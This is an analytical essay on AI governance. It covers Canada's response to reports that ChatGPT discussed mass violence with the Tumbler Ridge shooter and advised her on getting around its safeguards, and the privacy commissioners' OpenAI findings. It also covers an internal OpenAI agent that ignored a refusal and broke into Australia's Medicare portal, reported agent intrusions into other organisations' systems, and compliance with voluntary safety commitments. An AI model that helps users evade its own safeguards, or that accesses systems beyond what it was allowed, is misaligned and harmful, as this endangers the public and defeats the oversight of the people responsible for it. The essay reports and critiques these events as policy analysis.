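On 24 September, the US magazine Mother Jones described conversations from the shooter's two ChatGPT accounts. It reported that the chatbot had discussed mass violence with her and advised her on how to get around its safeguards. This is not an official finding, and Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* notes that the magazine's article does not describe its sources. Mark Follman, who wrote the Mother Jones article, told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken with several people who knew about the matter. He also said that ChatGPT had sometimes refused or pushed back. OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

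Solomon's office said he had not previously known about these conversations. If the magazine's report is right, the ministers had spent months discussing when OpenAI should report a user to the police without knowing what its product had told that user. Most of the promises they obtained were about detecting and reporting people. Only the promise on users in distress dealt directly with the chatbot's answers. O'Leary disclosed the second account in her letter but did not describe what was in it.

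OpenAI had a good reason not to give a user's private chats to a politician. It had also shared the second account with the police, and an RCMP spokesman said that every company that received a request in the investigation had complied. But if the chatbot's own answers were part of the problem, OpenAI could have told the ministers so in general terms, without handing over a transcript. The ministers could then have asked for promises about how the model behaves.

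Solomon's office responded to the article that OpenAI's measures mattered but that "it would be premature to say they are sufficient". Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies and the people who run them could be held accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applied to technology companies as it does to others, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address the issue that session, though it wasn't clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new. In November, a second Mother Jones article described further conversations about guns. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately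 comment.

Bill C-34 would legally require chatbot companies to act responsibly, including by reducing the risk of harmful content and setting up crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks these duties, together with existing criminal offences, would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, is more cautious and says the bill's effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*, 2026). *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wants Ottawa to go further and address AI's sycophantic behaviour. That concern seems more pressing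 after the reports of what ChatGPT told the shooter, because a system that tends to please its user may keep helping when it should stop.

Dehaas opposes the bill in *The Safe Social Media Act is a threat to free speech*. He objects to the new Digital Safety Commissioner, who would review companies' safety plans and could write further rules. He expects companies to remove lawful speech to avoid trouble, and he cites a study of the EU's online-content law in which 99.7 percent of the comments that disappeared from selected German Facebook pages were legal. Comments can disappear for other reasons, so we can't tell from that figure how many were removed because of the law. His worry still applies to a vague duty to prevent "harmful" answers, which a cautious developer could meet by making its chatbot refuse to discuss violence at all.

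On 19 November, a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on the bill, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026). The bill then had to pass further stages in both houses, so OpenAI almost certainly had no duty under it at the start of December, ten months after the shooting.

### More reports to the police, with no one checking them

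Some critics thought Ottawa was asking for the wrong thing. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit in February that lower, mandatory thresholds for reporting chats to the police could harm privacy. He said Canadians would not want Google to monitor their email and report on it, and he saw no significant difference with a chatbot.

An example with invented figures supports his case. Suppose that 10 million Canadians use a chatbot and 20 of them are planning an attack. An automated system flags 90 percent of the planners and 0.1 percent of everyone else, so reviewers receive 18 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the reviewers recognise every planner and clear 99 percent of the harmless accounts, they refer 18 dangerous people and about 100 innocent ones to the police. If the company lowers the threshold for referral and reviewers clear only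 95 percent, they refer about 500 innocent people. The lower threshold could still save lives if reviewers would have missed some planners under the stricter one. But under the agreement with Solomon, it is still mainly OpenAI that decides how many wrongful referrals are acceptable.

Geist was talking about mandatory standards, but a voluntary promise may be worse for users. A law could make the company publish how many people it refers, let a privacy commissioner inspect a sample of referrals, and give someone wrongly reported a way to complain. None of the promises to Solomon clearly provides for any of this. The closest is a promise only to consider how OpenAI might include Canadian privacy experts. O'Leary wrote that the company tries to protect "the vast majority of people who use our tools responsibly" while acting on threats to life, and called referrals complex decisions. They are,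 and that is a good reason for someone outside the company to review them.

The technology commentator Amber Mac rejects the comparison with email because companies design chatbots to be agreeable and persuasive. Unlike an email service, a chatbot writes half of the conversation. Her point supports regulating the chatbot's replies first. A developer can reduce the danger without reporting more users to the police by training its model to stop helping with violent plans. Some referrals would still be necessary because the training would not stop everyone, but it carries less risk for innocent users than a lower reporting threshold.

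### The privacy investigation

While the ministers wanted OpenAI to watch its users more closely, the privacy commissioners were finishing a case about the personal information it already had. The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, had received a complaint in April 2023 that OpenAI was using personal information without consent. A month later he widened the inquiry and carried it out jointly with the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, according to Mondaq's *Actionable Privacy Practice Takeaways From The Joint Investigation Of OpenAI*. They studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time.

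OpenAI first disputed that Canadian law applied, because it had no physical presence in the country when the events in the complaint took place. The commissioners rejected this, since the company had offered its services to Canadians and used their data. They published their findings on 6 May 2026, and these are official conclusions, unlike the allegations about the shooter's chats. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* summarises them:

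- OpenAI collected vast amounts of personal information, which could include people's health and political views and information about children, without adequate safeguards to keep it out of training.
- It did not obtain valid consent, and many users didn't know that it was training models on their data.
- It did not warn people enough that ChatGPT could make false statements, including about individuals.
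- It did not give everyone an easy way to see, correct or delete their information.
- It released ChatGPT without having fully addressed privacy risks that it knew about.

The commissioners accepted that developing ChatGPT could be an appropriate purpose for using personal data, as Mondaq's *Canada’s OpenAI Findings* explains.

Dufresne declared the complaint "well founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken federal law but he would treat the matter as settled if the company kept its remaining promises. OpenAI had already retired the older models and started using a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in its training data. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, Dufresne (2026) concluded that these measures and the promised ones would address his concerns under the federal act.

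The three provincial authorities saw the same evidence and promises but reached different results, mainly because their laws treat consent differently. Scassa (2026), in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, explains that Dufresne allowed OpenAI, with its new safeguards, to rely on "implied consent", which treats people as having agreed even though nobody asked them. The laws of British Columbia and Alberta contain no such concept, so their commissioners found the complaint unresolved. Quebec's commission considered the complaint conditionally resolved on appropriate purposes, individual rights and accountability, but unresolved on consent.

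Scassa, a law professor, thinks it is close to fantasy to say that people implicitly consent when a company scrapes their data from the internet. She blames outdated law more than she blames Dufresne, and sees value in a negotiated result that improves privacy and probably avoids litigation. Her view seems right if the alternative was several years in court over models that OpenAI had already withdrawn. But people whose data OpenAI had collected without permission got no compensation, and the company paid nothing for breaking the law.

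### What OpenAI owes the commissioners

OpenAI made these further promises, with deadlines that run from the publication of the findings:

- **Immediately:** publish more about its privacy practices, including the sources of its training data.
- **Within three months (6 August):** tell people who use ChatGPT's website without signing in, before their first prompt, that it may review their chats and use them for training, and advise them not to share sensitive information.
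- **Within six months (6 November):** make exports of users' data easier to understand, and explain better how to challenge what they contain.
- **Within six months:** confirm that it has put strong protections on old datasets that it keeps only as historical references, and regularly review whether to keep them.
- **Within six months:** test safeguards that should make its models refuse to reveal the name or birth date of a public figure's child or other underage relative who is not a public figure.

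OpenAI must also send the commissioners quarterly reports until it has met all these commitments. Counting from 6 May, two reports would have fallen due by early November. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI filed them or what they contain. The *Backgrounder* mentions no duty to publish the reports, so their absence from the news does not suggest that OpenAI missed a deadline. But the public cannot yet use them to judge whether OpenAI keeps its commitments.

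Outsiders can check some of these promises without relying on the reports. Anyone can open ChatGPT without signing in and see whether the notice appears, and any user can ask for a data export. The promise on old datasets is much weaker, because OpenAI only has to confirm to the commissioners that it has protected the datasets. Unless the commissioners inspect the company's systems, they will be relying on its own statement. The promise on relatives falls in between, because OpenAI agreed to test the safeguards without committing to a pass mark, but an outside researcher could try the same questions on the public chatbot.

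The commissioners' powers to punish OpenAI are limited and uneven. The federal commissioner can investigate and make recommendations, but he cannot fine a company and must go to the Federal Court for an order to change its practices. Quebec's commission has more power under its recently reformed law, including the power to fine. Scassa notes that the commission will consider OpenAI's response before deciding on further action, which could be a new investigation or an order. Dufresne used his announcement to call for updated privacy laws. Until those laws are updated, a company negotiating with him knows that the worst immediate consequence of refusing is probably a slow court case.

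### Speed against proof

The minister got his letter 16 days after the shooting, while the privacy commissioners took three years. A public authority can't wait three years when the next user might be planning an attack. The commissioners' slowness was also a problem because OpenAI trained and retired whole generations of models before they finished. But the commissioners used the time to establish what the company had done, so they could ask for specific fixes. Solomon negotiated before he knew what had gone wrong, and asked OpenAI to improve procedures he had not seen.

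Solomon could have copied the most useful parts of the privacy agreement without waiting, because setting a deadline for a promise and naming who will receive the proof don't require an investigation. He could also have published a short progress report every three months, with no details about individual users. OpenAI might have refused, but then he would have learned early how far he could rely on the company's cooperation.

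Solomon also had little to threaten OpenAI with. He recalled telling the company to "protect our children or the hammer comes down", but under responsive regulation a warning works only if the regulator has a sanction it can use next. His sanction was a new law, which takes many months to pass even when the government has a majority. When Canada signed a non-binding AI safety declaration in November, Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that anyone who wondered how well voluntary standards work could talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). That is too harsh on OpenAI's promises to Solomon, which it made after the killings, but it is a fair criticism of letting the company decide when to call the police.

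Legal powers did not bring quick answers either. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with the shooter. The commissioner's office says the company did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company is entitled to seek a review and may have good arguments, since the records concern private conversations. But O'Leary's letter had promised an "ongoing partnership" with federal and provincial governments in the same month that the commissioner made the original request.

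The province has also sued OpenAI for negligence, as have survivors and witnesses. The province's case could force the company to disclose internal records, but the government that brought it lost an election in the autumn. On 19 November, the day before the new premier was due to take office, Sharma publicly asked him to confirm that he would continue it.

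## What did Australia do after an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal?

Australia reviewed its own response, accepted 18 recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, but it did not penalise OpenAI. The agent had broken into a government server, so Australia held some evidence that OpenAI didn't control. Canada's ministers never had evidence of that kind. But Australia learned of the break-in only because OpenAI chose to report it.

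The Australian Government had not expected to need special powers for a case like this. In April, its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) said that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

### What the agent reached

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and a web portal where researchers can look up aggregated Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, reports that an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in June. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body, and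 then hacked into the Medicare portal.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a company spokesperson described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

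OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or set up continuing access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was a "clear indication" that it had obtained no personal details. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* conflicts with OpenAI's account by listing credentials among the data retrieved, but it is a Vietnamese retelling of another website's account and much weaker evidence than the email itself. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation that could settle whether credentials were taken, but the government has not published the results.

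The agent also visited three other government sites. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that these visits appeared "entirely normal" and that the agent had accessed only public information. According to the later timeline, the agent tried to get non-public data from one of the sites, which belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare. If that is correct, that visit was not entirely normal, even though Marles was right that the agent accessed only public information.

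### Ninety-two days

The table uses Australian Eastern Standard Time, so it dates the break-in to 19 June, although many reports give 18 June. Most of the dates come from the tabled papers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the Guardian's dates for the notice to the Signals Directorate and the first contact with OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
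| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the vulnerability is real |
| 15 September | Staff confirm it, and the agency tells the Signals Directorate |
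| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute know |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese has made the incident public, and the government orders a review |

Of the 92 days between the break-in and 19 September, 83 passed before OpenAI told the Australian government. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found out only when it reviewed past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, and then waited at least 29 days to tell the government. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay also left Services Australia with a security hole that OpenAI knew how to exploit. Staff could still confirm the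 vulnerability on 15 September, so someone else could have found and used it in the meantime.

Marles had met OpenAI's Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the email. Marles said Altman did not mention the incident. It is not public whether Altman knew about it then, but his security team had recorded it weeks earlier.

The government's own delay was shorter. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. After a weekend, staff worked overnight to test the flaw and secure the system. OpenAI had made their job harder by writing to a public inbox about a "security vulnerability", which made a break-in by its own agent look like an ordinary bug report. But OpenAI had also offered a briefing and supporting evidence in the email, and the agency did not take up the offer for 12 days. Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared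 for significant cyber incident* reported that auditors had already found the agency's arrangements for managing such incidents only "partly effective".

News that an AI agent had ignored a refusal and broken into a government server took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. That was too long, though it would have been reasonable for a minor flaw in a statistics website. Staff seem to have judged the urgency by how sensitive the data was, but the more important fact was that OpenAI had lost control of its agent.

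A reporting deadline alone would have removed only part of the delay. If a law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of its internal record, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If it had then spent the same nine days inside government, the prime minister's office would still have heard 66 days after the break-in. Because such a deadline starts only at discovery, a law would also have to make developers monitor their agents while they run to shorten the rest of the delay.

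### Why OpenAI faced no sanction

The most commonly reported explanation for the lack of charges is that OpenAI broke no law then in force. In September the government asked a taskforce to check whether it had, but government sources already thought a breach unlikely, according to an ABC report relayed by The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. No court has ruled on the question, and the government has not published a legal opinion. In November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution.

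Intent is likely to be the difficulty, because computer-crime laws usually punish a person who means to enter a system without permission, and OpenAI says the break-in was unintentional. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, seemed to have this in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The federal police gave a different reason, telling a parliamentary inquiry that they had begun no investigation or prosecution because they had received no formal report of a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-compiled digest of other outlets' reports. This is a weak explanation, because the victim was the government. Services Australia could have made a formal report and let the police and prosecutors decide whether the law applied. They might well have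 decided that it did not, but the public would then have had a reasoned answer from the officials responsible for giving one.

Even without a new law, the case for a heavy penalty was weak. The government said the direct harm was small, and OpenAI had reported itself. OpenAI's delay in telling the government deserved a penalty more than the break-in did, but no Australian law clearly required it to report the break-in.

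### What the companies told parliament

OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing planned for 1 October, citing short notice, and the Senate cancelled it. They appeared before parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 6 October. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee. Kwon said staff had written to technical counterparts because they treated the incident as a technical matter, but he now thought they should have gone directly to government officials.

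Kwon also said that OpenAI had changed its procedures so that it would report data security incidents immediately, and intervene immediately if it found its agents capable of unauthorised actions. Outsiders cannot easily verify either change. The reporting promise will be tested only when another incident happens, and if OpenAI doesn't report it, Australia may not know that it happened.

Both companies acknowledged to parliament in October that they could currently choose whether to tell the government about breaches by their agents, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. A firm has commercial reasons to want such a law, because it would bind competitors who might otherwise keep quiet. Supporting one in principle also commits the firm to little. The companies' views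 on the reporting deadline and the penalty for missing it would be more informative.

Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, said calls for new regulation raise the concern that AI companies "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". She said existing cybersecurity frameworks were plainly relevant to frontier developers, though she was speaking generally and did not say that OpenAI had broken a particular rule. The government should still determine which existing rules apply before it writes a new law, because a duty that already exists would be quicker to enforce.

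### What the rapid review decided

The government ordered a review as soon as the incident became public. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) covered whether existing laws and arrangements were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. The topics included reporting duties, what AI firms should owe the government during an incident, and whether current penalties were enough. PM&C ran the review with several agencies. Their knowledge was useful, but one of them, Services Australia, helped write the findings even though its own delays were at issue.

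On 10 November the government published the 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It withheld the findings and the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". That may be true, but nobody outside government can check his summary against the report. Some of the report probably describes weaknesses that an attacker could use, but it is harder to see why security would prevent the government from publishing a redacted version with its conclusions on OpenAI's legal position.

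A government that accepts a recommendation to "consider" something commits only to considering it. Some of the coverage missed this, including the Head Topics account, which said the government had accepted the creation of a new criminal offence. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the wording of the main recommendations. Ministers also made some firmer commitments, which are set out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman.

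| Measure | What the government has committed to | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A safety regulator that can impose "significant penalties" | Proposing it in legislation | A bill and the size of the penalties |
| Independent evaluation of frontier models | Requiring it by law, with the AI Safety Institute doing the assessments | A definition of which models count |
| Rapid reporting of incidents | Requiring it by law, although the review said only to "consider" time-limited reporting | The deadline and the threshold for reporting |
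| Protection for firms that report promptly | Exploring options | Any decision to adopt it |
| Criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules | Considering options | Any decision to adopt them |
| A "failure to prevent" offence | Considering options | Any decision to adopt it |

Ministers also said they would require developers to keep security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. None of this was law when they announced it, and the published recommendations created no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

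The protection for firms that report incidents needs careful design. The review suggested modelling it on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use information that a company gives them about a cyber incident. Under such a rule, a regulator could still penalise the firm using evidence obtained elsewhere. Head Topics describes something broader, in which firms that report promptly would get some protection from penalties. The theory of self-reporting supports reducing penalties for these firms, but not removing them completely. Piper Alderman notes that the ministers' announcement did not mention limited-use protection.

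The "failure to prevent" offence would apply to a developer whose model behaves harmfully if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", in the wording Information Age quotes. As described, it would require prosecutors to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate, but not that anyone there wanted the break-in. The company would hold most of the evidence about its precautions. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. A court might find it unreasonable to run an agent on the open internet without its usual safeguards, but it might also doubt that reading aggregate statistics and file names counts as harm.

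Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The offence described in the review applies to the company. A fine alone would not meet his objection, and the government would have to decide separately whether executives could face charges.

The proposed protections would also miss some developers, because they apply only to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. OpenAI does, so the threat of losing access to the market could influence it. But the Medicare break-in came from an internal agent, and a developer with no Australian customers could run a similar agent from abroad. The regulator would have little power over that firm, although the criminal law might apply to it if parliament wrote the offence to cover overseas attacks on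 Australian systems.

The plan depends on skilled staff as well as legal powers. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test advanced models and investigate serious incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reported similar calls for more money and staff at the AI Safety Institute. A right to evaluate models achieves little if the institute can't examine a finished model before its developer releases it.

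### Have the promised standards appeared?

By 1 December there was no public sign of the national AI standards that the government had promised by the end of the year. Reports on the timetable refer sometimes to these standards and sometimes to the bill that would give them force. In July, before anyone in government knew about the break-in, Albanese expected to bring the standards to parliament in early 2027, according to Yeniçağ's *Avustralya'dan yapay zeka hamlesi*. In September Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said the government would introduce the bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early the next year. By November the plan was again to introduce the bill in 2027. The incident may have made the government's plan tougher, but it does not seem to have sped it up.

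### What cooperation achieved before any law existed

Australia learned the most important fact, that the break-in had happened, through OpenAI's cooperation. There is no public sign that any Australian agency had noticed it in the 83 days before OpenAI's email. The email let Services Australia find the flaw and start fixing it, and the minister responsible then asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected government site. OpenAI also apologised and answered questions in parliament, and Altman admitted that the company had "problems with protocols", according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC. Australia might have received none of this cooperation if it had treated every such email as an admission of guilt.

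But OpenAI chose when to write, whom to write to and how much to include. It could also choose when to tell the public, and the tabled messages show that government staff worried it might announce the breach before they were ready. The government had no deadline to enforce and no legal consequence to threaten if OpenAI reported late. An apology from OpenAI also could not commit Anthropic or Google to report anything faster.

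Albanese was also trying to attract AI investment, while OpenAI and Anthropic had sought exemptions from copyright law, which his government refused. Those interests gave OpenAI a reason to repair its relationship with the government after the incident became public. They may also have made ministers reluctant to push for a prosecution that they expected to fail, though there is no public evidence of this.

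Until parliament passes the bill, reporting an incident like this one will remain mostly voluntary for developers. The government could reduce the risk now, without legislation, by giving each frontier developer a 24-hour contact and asking it to promise publicly to report incidents within a fixed number of days. If a developer refused, ministers would see which duties the bill most needs to make compulsory.

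## Do AI developers keep their voluntary commitments?

AI developers keep some of their voluntary commitments, especially those that also help them sell products, but outsiders often can't tell whether they keep the rest. The best evidence concerns eight promises that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies against each promise.

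### How the study scored 16 companies

The commitments don't specify what a company has to do to fulfil them. In one, companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and wrote a test for each. One indicator concerns the promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of a product. A company scores 1 if its documents name such a team and indicate that the team has the resources or authority to act, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on every indicator, and a company's total is the share it satisfies.

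The researchers counted only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Two of them scored all 480 items separately. They agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest. Their agreement was clearly better than the roughly 50 percent expected if both had awarded points at random at the study's average rate, but it also suggests that many of the promises are hard to interpret, even for people who have studied them closely.

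The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3), and Apple came last with 13.3. Average scores varied even more between the eight commitments than scores did between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Publish models' capabilities, limitations and test results | 64% |
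| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models in tests to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because of Palantir, a data-analysis company that does not build frontier models. Palantir gets full marks by default for protecting model weights in the study's detailed scores, which raises the average to 23 percent. If Palantir scores zero, the average is 17 percent, the figure in the study's summary. The same problem affects more companies in the top row. Eight of the 16 companies don't make audio or image models, and most of those eight got full marks because they had nothing to label.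 The other eight averaged 84 percent.

### A zero is not proof of a broken promise

A company scores zero for anything it does without publishing evidence. Salesforce said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because its documents didn't show that the exercises covered the risks named in the commitment. Secrecy can be reasonable, since a full public description of how a company guards its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have published something without helping thieves.

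The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company did something else that contradicted it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

The fairest commitment to test is public reporting, because it is the only one of the eight in which companies promised to publish something. A company that publishes nothing may therefore be breaking its word. All 16 companies described what their models can do, but they also do this to advertise them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published evaluations of severe risks such as help with biological weapons. The other 11 have a partial defence, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than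 the industry's best at the time, or, in the September version, than the company's own best, and some models in the study may not have met that threshold.

We also can't tell from the study how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, although both groups had signed more than 15 months before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what they committed to do. If so, OpenAI's 83 percent may mostly reflect things it would have done anyway.

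The White House set up no system to monitor the promises, which makes it harder to judge whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did and what they changed because of it. Anthropic maintains a web page that matches its actions to its promises. The page is useful to outsiders, but it is Anthropic's own account of its record.

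### The Seoul deadline

The next large set of promises was easier to check because one of them had a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, some of which had also made the earlier promises, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits in their framework.

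Most of the 16 original signatories published a safety policy roughly on time. METR's list of such policies included 12 companies in March 2025, ten of them original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were not on the list. The ten include xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although it had published only a draft that applied to future models. xAI promised a final version within three months and took about six.

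Missing the deadline had no formal consequence, and some companies have still not caught up. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had no published framework. It also recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

Publishing a framework is also the easier part of the promise. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had become more complete, but sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against executives' wishes. A developer can hardly breach a framework that refers to "significant risk" without defining it, because the developer decides what counts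 as significant.

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. Twenty-two days later, it published a six-page account of the model and its testing, and it added more detail in late April. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

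The parliamentarians had a good point, because people used the model for three weeks before they could read anything about its safety tests. But neither the Seoul commitments nor the 2023 ones say how soon after a release the safety report must appear, or whether an experimental version counts as a release. Google could be late by ordinary standards without missing a stated deadline. A regulator can prevent this argument by requiring the report on the day the public first gets access, whatever the company calls the version.

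### What the outside ratings measure

Two regular ratings now compare developers. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, publishes one of them, the AI Safety Index, twice a year to put reputational pressure on companies. Seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme dangers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on the American four-point scale (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

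The experts rely mostly on public documents, plus a survey the institute sends to the companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The other five did, the same number that Cumming (2025) reported for the previous edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. A low grade can therefore reflect a company's failure to answer the survey as well as poor practice. Each expert also decides how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the seven agreed.

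According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objected that the rating doesn't suit the way it develops models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, and it is right that some ordinary safeguards, such as cutting off a user, don't apply to it. But a company that can't recall a model has more reason to test it before release and publish the results, and developers of open models can do both.

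A high grade in the July index did not rule out serious safety failures. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic got the best overall grade, although its models had already entered other organisations' systems without anyone at Anthropic noticing. The experts may still have ranked the companies correctly, but even a correct ranking is little evidence of how safe the best company is.

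The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only what companies disclose. It uses 100 indicators covering how a company built its model, what the model can do, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the largest drops were Meta's, from 60 to 31, and Mistral's, from 55 to 18.

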